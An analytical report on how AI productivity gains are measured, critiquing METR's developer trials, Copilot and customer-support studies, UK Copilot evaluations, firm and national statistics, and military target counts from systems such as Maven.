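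The Copilot trials were strong in that they randomly assigned the tool to ordinary employees doing their usual work. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. It also reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments, while the academics analyzed the data. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot.

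The data cleaning looks harmless. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues dropped 225 of 1,746 people, and 208 of those 225 were not software developers. However, Peng (2024) registered the study in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* more than a year after the experiments ended, so the registration is not evidence that the researchers chose their outcomes before seeing the results. The outcomes it lists are pull requests, commits and builds, all of which are counts.

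A "completed task" in these trials was a completed pull request, and the developers decided what went into each one. Suppose a developer finishes ten pieces of work a week, each as one pull request. If Copilot makes it easier to package work in small portions, the developer might split about a quarter of those pieces into two pull requests each. The count would rise to about 12.5, a 25% gain with no extra work done, which is almost exactly the published effect. Cui and colleagues' randomization rules out keener developers as the cause of the difference, but it cannot rule out smaller pull requests, because Copilot itself could have changed what developers put in each one. The count also gives a trivial change the same weight as a difficult one.

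### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) raises this objection to studies that count lines, commits or pull requests. In their own trial at METR, the researchers defined the tasks before randomly assigning them. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and demanding, averaging about 1.1 million lines of code. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

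Each developer listed real work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, split into tasks of up to two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers recorded their screens, reported their hours and put each change through the project's normal review. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

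Because the tasks were listed before they were randomly assigned, developers could not look faster by splitting a task in two. Randomizing tasks also let each developer serve as their own comparison, since a slow, careful developer was slow and careful in both conditions.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The effect is the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time without it, minus one. Before any correction, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed. But the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues could correct for this only because they had collected the forecasts in advance. After the correction, tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

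The 19% slowdown is the effect of allowing AI, whether or not developers used it. In the recordings that METR labeled, developers used no AI in about 16% of the tasks where they could have. If having AI available didn't change how long those tasks took, the slowdown on tasks where developers did use AI was closer to 23%.

### Why it might have happened

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, unclear evidence on ten, and evidence against six. All five could have contributed. The developers expected too much from AI, so they probably used it where it didn't help. They knew their code extremely well, and slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were big and old. The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up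 over years on a project.

The recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, and checking its output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They were also idle a little more often.

METR found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings, so developers mostly followed the rules. Developers who used comparable editors in both conditions still slowed down by 24%, so the unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the result. The role of inexperience with AI is less clear. Kwa blames it for part of the developers' misjudgment. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and a similar slowdown among people who had used it before, but they consider the question open.

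The trial also left open whether AI led developers to do more than each task required. Developers produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks where AI was allowed. If some of those lines were useful extras, the trial counted the time spent on them but not their value.

Sixteen people on mature projects do not represent all programmers, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from them. They think AI could well have produced large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The lower end of the interval, 2%, is also close to no effect.

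Repeated trials of the same treatment in medicine and economics often disagree by more than chance would explain, because the participants and settings differ. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, adds that kind of variation to METR's result and estimates a 66–79% probability that the average effect was a slowdown. With the variation typical of economics, the average effect on task time could be anywhere from a 55% cut to a 193% increase. With one version of the medical figures, the range shrinks to between a 29% cut and a 70% increase. A single trial can't show how much trials vary, so the width of the range depends almost entirely on which field's figures are used. Either way, METR's result was good evidence about those developers using those tools, and fairly weak evidence about anyone else.

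### Felt speed and measured speed

Going by the trial's averages, developers expected a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed it had taken about 80 minutes, but it had taken 119.

Experts predicted the effect no better than the participants did. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict it, and the economists expected tasks to take 39% less time, while the specialists expected 38% less.

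The developers had a decent idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. Their mistake was about AI's effect on their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time, particularly when some of that time is spent waiting for an answer.

METR (2025) describes a debate among its staff over whether to announce that AI had slowed the developers down or only that it had helped much less than they believed. The gap between belief and result is the more robust finding, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the developers were still wrong by 22 percentage points. The gap also matters most to an organization that asks staff how much time AI saves them. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey were different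 people answering a different question, but they estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when the trial was under way.

### The follow-up that developers would not sit still for

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with the same design and newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, which described them as unreliable.

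With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warns that online posts have presented the first result as a proven 18% boost, which METR never claimed.

The returning developers went from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less, which is a large change. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so the improvement in the models may not explain all of it. METR also cut the pay between the trials, and only ten of the original 16 developers took part again.

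METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks had dropped out of the trial. By late 2025, more developers said they would not do half their work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", and said the same work would take 20 hours without it.

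A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 10%, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten by 52%, from 38 hours to 18.2. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. The researchers would see nothing wrong in their data, and the confidence interval would not reflect the missing task, since it accounts only for chance.

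METR reported other problems too, and they do not all push the same way:

| Problem | Effect on the measured benefit of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers refused to take part | Too low | The people who expect most from AI are missing |
| Developers held back tasks | Too low | The tasks that AI speeds up most are missing |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Too low | Refusing costs a developer less, so more refuse |
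| Developers abandoned tasks they had to do by hand | Probably too low | The tasks left in the comparison group are the less painful ones |
| Developers ran agents while doing other work | Probably too low | They may report an hour on one task that also went into another |
| Agents changed which tasks people attempted | Too high, as a measure of value | The list leans toward work that AI does well |
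| The finished work differed in quality | Either way | Extra tests and documentation go uncredited, and so does sloppy code |

One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR (2026) attributes the refusals and withheld tasks mainly to rising expectations of AI, and says the lower pay probably contributed. It thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound and that developers got more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It also notes that the missing people and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias.

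The refusals are weaker evidence of a speedup than they seem, even though people were turning down money to keep their tools. Most of the developers in the earlier trial kept using Cursor, which had slowed them down.

### How much the missing work could matter

METR published its data, so outsiders could check how much the effect varied. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, pooled all the developers and found a 6% speedup. Tasks on which a developer had forecast, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour went 12% faster with AI, and the others went 5% faster. The forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, though much less than the developers thought.

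TFD also estimated each developer's speedup, using a model that pulls extreme values toward the average to avoid mistaking luck for skill. The highest was 25%. To gauge the effect of the missing data, TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the top of those observed. Under this assumption, the estimated speedup rose to about 20%.

This is a rough exercise, as TFD says. The one-hour cutoff was chosen after some experimentation, with a preference for large differences, and the post gives no confidence intervals. The key assumption is doubtful, because developers may have withheld exactly the tasks that AI speeds up dramatically, and those tasks would not resemble anything in the data. If AI instead cut the time for the missing half by 50%, the average saving would be about 28%. Still, the reanalysis shows no sign of a dramatic gain within the trial. Any such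 gain would have to be in work that METR never saw, which is possible but hard to confirm with this design.

### Randomizing people instead of tasks

One of METR's proposed fixes for the study is to randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hide particular tasks. Those with AI could also reorganize their work around it, which may produce much of the benefit. A trial that switches AI on and off every two hours tends to suppress that reorganization.

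But a developer who dreads two hours without AI will dread two months even more, so METR expects more refusals. The estimates also become noisier. Suppose AI has no effect, and a trial randomly splits four developers into two groups of two. Two of the developers typically need one hour for a task, and the other two need three. Both slow developers land in the same group in two of the six equally likely splits, so a third of the time the trial would show a threefold difference between the groups. Such chance differences mostly average out with 4,867 developers, as in the company trials, but METR had 57.

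Unlike METR, a company can offer a new tool to a random half of its staff before the rest, as Microsoft did, without taking away anything people already have. This works only once per tool, and only before staff have started using it on their own.

In other kinds of work, randomizing tasks may still be the better choice. Reviewers at the claims office don't choose which claims come in. The office could randomly assign each file on arrival to the AI system or to ordinary review, and no reviewer could keep the tedious ones out of the trial. It would only need to check that reviewers finished their assigned files in both conditions.

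### Shorter and better-paid trials

Another option is to run the trial for a few intense days and pay enough that people accept the rules. METR's first trial took about 490 hours of developers' time and paid them roughly $74,000. If the 800 tasks in the follow-up had also averaged two hours, paying the first trial's hourly rate would have added about $160,000. Although that is a lot for a nonprofit, a company deciding whether to license a tool for thousands of engineers could easily afford it.

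Paying developers makes them more willing to take part in a trial, but it may not persuade the heaviest AI users, who are the hardest to replace. A short trial also misses anything that takes longer, such as learning to use a tool well or maintaining the code a year later.

### Watching instead of randomizing

Analysts can sometimes find a decent comparison in records that organizations already keep. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Firms that had not yet adopted the tools provided an estimate of how the adopters would have done without them. They found that both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but that only part of the gain reached software output. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

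The result is consistent with a review bottleneck, and the study didn't require any developer to give up AI. Its weakness is that firms choose when to adopt. If a firm buys agents just as it launches a new product, the burst of activity from the launch will look like an effect of the agents.

Sometimes an outsider decides which AI model developers can use. A US export control directive cut off every customer's access to Fable 5, then a new Anthropic model, from June 12 to July 1, 2026. The strongest model still available, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing how often projects accepted pull requests from Fable 5 users and from developers who never used it.

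The title states a broader conclusion than the experiment can support. The suspension tests only the merge rate, the share of proposed changes that get merged. Someone who proposes twice as many changes at the same quality has the same merge rate as before. The evidence on how much people merged per week comes from eight model upgrades, where developers chose their own models, so the heavy-user problem applies again. Anthropic also released Fable 5 on June 9, so developers had only three days to use it before the suspension began.

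METR could also use surveys with better questions and records of how people spend their time. A third option is to test what AI agents can do alone, which avoids the problem of human reluctance. But these tests measure what a model can finish, which may be quite different from how much a developer gains by working with it.

### Fixed tasks, and comparing one model with another

The oldest and simplest design gives everyone the same task and randomly assigns who gets the AI. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) used it in GitHub's web-server trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. Because the researchers set the task, developers can't withhold tasks or inflate the number they complete. But Becker and colleagues object that such a server probably resembles much of the models' training data. Developers given a fixed task also lack the deep knowledge of a codebase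 that may have made AI less useful in METR's first trial, so this design tends to overstate the AI's benefit.

METR returned to this design for its November 2026 trial of Fable 5 against Opus 4.6. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed the main reason to refuse, but it also means the 1.8-fold speedup is relative to Opus 4.6 rather than to unaided work. A 2026 LessWrong proposal, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, recommends running such trials regularly, with organizers collecting fresh tasks and engineers trying them with different models. It acknowledges that every method it suggests has blind spots and recommends using them all.

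A chain of such comparisons could eventually link today's models to unaided work, if someone measured one model in the chain against people working by hand. Errors would build up along the chain, and a task that suited 2025 models might be trivial for later ones. The one comparison made so far already suggests that the 2025 slowdown is out of date. Even if Opus 4.6 had slowed people down on METR's task as much as the early-2025 tools did in the first trial, which is a very pessimistic assumption, people with Fable 5 would still have worked about 1.5 times as fast as people without AI (1.8 divided by 1.19).

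This is one pilot on one task, and a developer fixing a bug in a ten-year-old project may gain less. But when METR assessed Anthropic, it attributed most of the company's faster progress on well-defined tasks to AI, which also points to real gains. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

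## Looking for results across the whole organization

A developer who finishes a task sooner, as people in METR's latest trial did, has not yet changed anything for the company's customers, its accounts or anyone's pay. To find out whether faster work leads to such changes, researchers have to look beyond the task to the rest of the organization. They have done this most closely in customer support, where companies already record how each conversation ended.

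### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 human support agents at a large software company that gave many of them an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. This is a better measure than chats per hour because it excludes chats that leave the customer's problem unsolved.

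Most of the gain still came from higher volume. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found that agents spent 9% less time on each chat and handled 14% more chats an hour, since they often ran several at once. The share of chats they resolved rose only from 82% to about 83%, and customer satisfaction stayed the same.

Gains varied widely around the average. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 34% more problems per hour. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, so a count of chats would have understated their progress. The most skilled agents barely got faster, and their quality fell slightly.

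Cruder comparisons of the same records would have given much larger figures. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it. But the agents who got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand, so their rate rose by only 25%, and support agents improve with experience even without an assistant. After adjusting for the earlier difference and for experience, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 14% in the working paper.

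They also found that fewer agents quit. This should show up in the company's accounts, since industry estimates put the cost of replacing an agent at $10,000 to $20,000. They had no data on wages or on how many people the company later employed. If customers bring the same number of problems, resolving 15% more per hour cuts the hours needed by 13%. The company gains from this only if it pays for fewer hours or finds useful work for the hours freed.

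*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a similar assistant at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which built the tool and employs two of the researchers. The trial covered 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, and about half of them got the assistant for four weeks in early 2024.

| Measure | Usual level | Effect of having the assistant |
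|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's problem | 36 seconds | 7.9% shorter |
| Length of the chat | 7 minutes 46 seconds | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | 3.46 | 0.04 higher |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | 1.2 points lower |
| Customers who returned with the same problem within three days | 38% | No significant change |

Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that the effects of using them were about four times as large. Even then, customers liked the service better but were no less likely to come back with the same problem. Better service has some value, but a manager who counts chats should watch the last row closely, because each returning customer adds another chat, so a team that fixes problems badly has more chats to count.

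The best-rated agents got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back for further help. Agents at Alibaba handle nearly three chats at once, and the top ones spent longer away from each conversation when they used AI. Since both studies found losses among the strongest staff, a company might do better to give such a tool to newer staff and let the best agents decide whether to use it.

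### Less time on email

Office work has no equivalent of a resolved problem, so researchers often measure how people spend their time. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft worked with 66 large firms to test Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into its email, document and meeting software. Half of the 7,137 participants, chosen at random, received it for six months. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tracked both groups through the software's activity records.

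Participants had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours, and using it in at least half of the weeks cut it by 3.6. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, an article on AI and productivity, reports a reduction of about two hours for active users in the later months of the study.

The 3.6-hour figure for regular users assumes that occasional users saved no time. Dillon and colleagues in effect divided the 1.3 hours by the share of people who became regular users because they had access, about 36%. If occasional users also saved some time, 3.6 hours is too high. A manager considering buying licences for everyone should use the 1.3-hour figure.

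The researchers could not find the saved time elsewhere in their data. People with Copilot replied to as many emails as before, spent as long in meetings, and finished about the same number of documents, though regular users completed shared documents about 25% sooner. Regular users gained nearly four hours a week of "concentration time", but Dillon and colleagues defined this as half-hour blocks without email activity, so the gain mostly reflects the drop in time spent on email.

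Activity records don't contain the content of anyone's work, so the study would have missed it if people used the hours to think harder about a contract or talk to a customer. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, found as many firms where meeting time fell significantly as firms where it rose.

Dillon and colleagues think people changed what they could change alone. Anyone can handle their own inbox differently, but shortening a meeting takes agreement from colleagues. Firms could buy only 300 licences each, so the typical participant had one close colleague with Copilot. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test it well. Even in the half of the sample with more Copilot users among their close colleagues, only 37% of those colleagues had Copilot on average.

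### Twenty-six minutes a day

The British government tested the same product with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

The 26 minutes come from a survey that 7,115 people answered. They chose from ranges that started at "none or less than 5 minutes", so nobody could report losing time. The respondents also seem to have been keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, while usage records show that about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the people who didn't answer saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. But the survey may have understated some large savings, because the analysts counted every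 answer of "more than an hour" as 60 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, did its own evaluation, which looked at productivity as well as time saved. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), analysts asked the holders of 1,000 licences to keep a diary for a week, and 32% did. For each task, the analysts subtracted the time taken from the person's estimate of how long it would have taken without Copilot. If people discarded the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time as a loss. This method is too strict about the additional tasks, some of which were probably worth doing.

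The analysts found small time savings on most kinds of task, with the largest in writing, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* adds that people made slides more than seven minutes faster with Copilot, but the slides were worse and needed corrections.

The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the savings had made anyone more productive. Its evaluation was not well equipped to detect a gain, because it had no proper comparison group and relied partly on interviews with six colleagues without Copilot, who had noticed no improvement in those who had it. The two evaluations therefore don't contradict each other. Staff believed they had saved time, but nobody could identify how they had used it.

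An organization can look for the saved time more directly. Suppose 40 reviewers in the claims office each save 26 minutes a day. Together they save more than 17 hours a day, equivalent to over two full-time posts. That could show up as less overtime, a shorter queue, a vacancy the office no longer needs to fill, or more phone calls to claimants. If none of these has changed, the reviewers may have overestimated the saving, or the minutes may have come in pieces too short to use. They may also have had a calmer day, which is good for them but doesn't appear in any budget. The Decoder points out that employees have reason to keep quiet about time they save, because admitting it invites more work.

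### Pay and profits

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' survey answers about chatbot use to official records of their pay and working hours. The Decoder reports that they found no effect on either two years after chatbots arrived, and could largely rule out effects above 2%. Workers' tasks and their moves between occupations had changed.

Official records avoid enthusiastic self-reports, but pay is an indirect measure of productivity because an employer can keep the gain or pass it on to customers through lower prices. Recorded hours may also stay the same when someone finishes early and fills the afternoon with something else. The 2% limit is fairly tight, though smaller gains could go undetected. In survey data from the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, people who used generative AI saved about 5.4% of their working hours. If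 a third of that reached their pay, it would rise by 1.8%, which is below the limit.

Company accounts are even less sensitive. The St. Louis Fed data imply a saving of 1.4% of hours across the whole workforce, including non-users. A company with £100 million in revenue and a £30 million payroll would save £420,000 if it turned all those hours into cash. That is about 0.4% of revenue, which an ordinary good or bad month for sales would hide.

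In early 2026, the accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* reports that 12% said AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, while 56% said they were getting nothing out of it. The 56% figure is evidence against large savings so far. It is weaker evidence against small ones, because a chief executive would hardly notice savings worth 0.4% of revenue and knows no better than anyone else what the year would have looked like without AI.

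In a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by Section, an AI consulting firm, more than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while two-thirds of ordinary employees said it saved them two hours or less. Platformer suspects that executives are mistaking a lot of output for results. Executives' work may also suit AI better, or they may be creating extra work for other people. In another survey, by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, 40% of workers said that in the past month they had received AI-generated material that looked fine but lacked substance, and that dealing with it took nearly two hours each time. If an executive saves an hour on a plan and three people then spend two hours each repairing it, the organization has lost five hours, even though the executive can truthfully report saving one.

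### A result that nobody could check

One widely cited paper seemed to trace a gain from AI most of the way to the market. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing new materials to its 1,018 research scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The reported effect shrank at each step toward a product, as an experienced evaluator would expect, which made the story more believable.

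In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the website that hosted it. Dillon and colleagues had listed it among the few early studies of generative AI in real workplaces in a version of their paper dated the same month.

Readers had almost no way to check the data. Toner-Rodgers did not name the company, so readers could not ask it whether the experiment had taken place, and did not publish the records, so they could not repeat the analysis. MIT kept the findings of its review confidential, citing student privacy, and outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

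Leaving a company unnamed isn't suspicious in itself. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't name theirs either, and few firms would allow such studies otherwise. Their result is easier to trust because several people worked with the data, and because different researchers later found similar gains for weaker agents and losses for the strongest at a company they did name. A manager who hears about a spectacular result at an unnamed firm can ask who besides the author has seen the records and whether anyone has found something similar elsewhere.

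### Why gains may appear later

Defenders of AI usually respond to these thin results by saying that organizations need time. According to The Decoder, personal computers, the internet and cloud computing took about a decade to have a measurable effect on productivity. Firms pay for training and new procedures first and benefit afterwards, so measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern that economists call the productivity J-curve.

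A study of European firms by Aldasoro and colleagues, summarized by The Decoder, fits this account. In the study, AI adoption raised labor productivity by 4% on average without reducing employment in the short term. The effect was stronger in medium-sized and large firms, and in firms that had done more of the reorganizing by also investing in software, data and training.

People can use the argument to excuse any disappointing result for ten years. It becomes testable if an organization states in advance what will change and when. If the claims office expects to move ten reviewers from reading files to phoning claimants by September, an evaluator can check in September whether they are making those calls, long before any effect could show in the accounts.

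Averages can also hide people who gain a great deal. If a tenth of the staff double their output and nobody else changes, the average rises by only 10%. In Microsoft's experiment, participants with Copilot used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another, and the firm a person worked for predicted use better than their earlier work habits did. In another PwC survey that Platformer cites, 92% of people who used AI daily said they were more productive than their peers, though many of them may have been more productive before they started using AI. Still, the firms with heavy use are the obvious place to look for large gains. But a company that has bought licences for everyone gets the average gain until it can get more people to work like the heavy users.

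The strongest objection to the discouraging findings is that they are old. The software company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study introduced its assistant mainly between November 2020 and February 2021. Alibaba's experiment dates from early 2024, Microsoft's ended that October, and the British trials ended that December. The assistants in these studies mostly suggested, summarized and drafted. Agents in 2026 can finish whole pieces of work, so a study in which Copilot shortened the time people spent on email is weak evidence about a company that hands an entire process to agents. This doesn't mean that agents have already improved results across whole organizations. They produce far more than the older assistants did, and human reviewers may not keep up.

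The newest national statistics don't settle much either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so there is no sign of a sudden boom. But AI's effect may be small. Forecasts that The Decoder collected from the OECD, the Penn Wharton budget model and Anthropic put it at between a few tenths of a percentage point and about one point a year. If AI had added 0.3 points, productivity would have grown by 1.8% without it, a difference too small to detect in these statistics.

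National output also includes the construction of AI infrastructure. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) linked part of the latest upward revision to business investment in AI. A new data center adds to output while it is still being built, whether or not the companies that later rent its computers get better at their work.

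## Target counts in military operations

Armed forces also report the benefits of AI as volume, usually the number of targets. In military usage, a target is a place, object or person that a force is considering attacking. Analysts or software identify it, staff check the intelligence behind it, lawyers and officers review it, a commander approves it, a crew strikes it, and analysts assess the damage. A target count can come from any of these stages. Unlike a wrong refusal in the claims office, which the claimant can appeal, a strike on the wrong building is irreversible.

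### Proposed, approved or struck

Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that with an AI system it produced 100 in a day and attacked about half of them.

The American figures concern Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map, marks possible targets and suggests ways to strike them. Two Washington research groups, CSIS in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and CSET in a separate paper, describe what Maven did for the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives the White House's count for the campaign that began on February 28, 2026.

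| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day, against 50 a year before | Kochavi | Proposed targets, about half of them later struck |
| 20 people doing work that took 2,000 in 2003 | CSIS and CSET | Staff needed, in a series of exercises |
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | CSIS | Targets struck |
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | The White House | Targets struck |

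Kochavi compared the targets produced in one day of war with those produced in a whole year. The system did this work during the eleven-day war of May 2021, when 100 a day would have made 1,100 targets, or 22 times the old yearly total. That is a large increase, but far less than the 730-fold rise implied by extending the daily rate over a year. The number of proposed targets would also rise if officers began to accept less important ones.

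The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is between a team in an exercise and one in the invasion of Iraq. An exercise has no enemy trying to hide or deceive, and the newer team also had drones, networks and digital maps that had improved over twenty years. The relevant comparison is with a modern team without Maven, which would probably need more than 20 people but far fewer than 2,000.

Accounts of the first day of US strikes on Iran disagree about what the figure of 1,000 targets refers to. CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Many of the sites had probably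 been on file for years, in which case the software only sorted, matched and scheduled them.

CSIS describes the first day's target count as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But a force can only strike as many targets as its aircraft, missiles and crews can reach, and the United States had time to position these before the war. Some of the increase may therefore be due to this preparation rather than to Maven.

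The later slowdown fits this reading. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, put the total at 5,500 on March 11, the twelfth day, in a briefing that CSET cites. That is an average of about 460 targets a day, compared with about 290 over the remaining 26 days. If software had been the only limit, the pace should have held up better. Crews may have run short of prepared targets, weapons, or things worth hitting.

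The White House breaks down about 38% of its total of 13,000 into more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites. Unlike the total, the breakdown shows what the force was aiming at. It doesn't show how many strikes hit what the planners thought they were hitting, whether losing the sites weakened Iran's forces, or how many civilians died.

The White House also said that every target was a legitimate military one. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities. According to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, Cooper denied that American munitions were involved in any of these 39 cases except one, a school in the city of Minab. In one of the cases Cooper denied, every source that named an attacker blamed the United States and Israel. The public record is therefore consistent with anything from one such error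 to several dozen, and it would not include an empty warehouse that was wrongly identified as a target.

### How often the identification is right

The accuracy figures that people usually cite are old. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

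The models have changed since then. CSIS reports that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically, but it cites features and users as support and gives no newer accuracy rate. It also states that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers about 80,000 by 2026 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. These user counts are evidence of adoption, like the token counts in software companies.

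Maven could be useful even at 60% accuracy. Suppose it labels 10,000 objects in the time an analyst labels 100. Maven gets 6,000 right, and the analyst gets 84 right. If a human then checks each of Maven's labels and judges it correctly 84% of the time, 5,040 correct labels and 640 wrong ones pass. About 11% of the labels that pass are wrong, compared with 16% for the analyst working alone, and there are 60 times as many correct labels as the analyst produced.

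This works only if reviewers make all 10,000 checks. If each check takes as long as labelling an object from scratch, checking takes 100 times as long as the analyst's original job. If reviewers approve the labels without checking them, 40% of the labels are wrong. The calculation also assumes that reviewers judge independently of the machine, but people tend to defer to its advice.

Two systems could also both score 84% even if one missed tanks and the other mistook school buses for tanks. Both rates in the Pentagon data measure object recognition in images. A system that recognized buildings perfectly could still mark a school as a naval office if the building's record were wrong.

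### Trials that scored the plans

The US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which crews and AI tools planned responses to simulated situations. Unusually, it scored the plans as well as timing them.

In DASH-2 in 2025, software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human planners produced three in about 16 minutes, according to Major General Robert Claude. The software was about 400 times as fast per plan, but not all of its plans were workable. The flaws could be subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and an evaluator with only the timing data would have missed them.

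The results of DASH-3 were much better. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. If the figures are sound, a staff using this tool would get more good plans in less time, so speed would not come at the expense of quality in this task.

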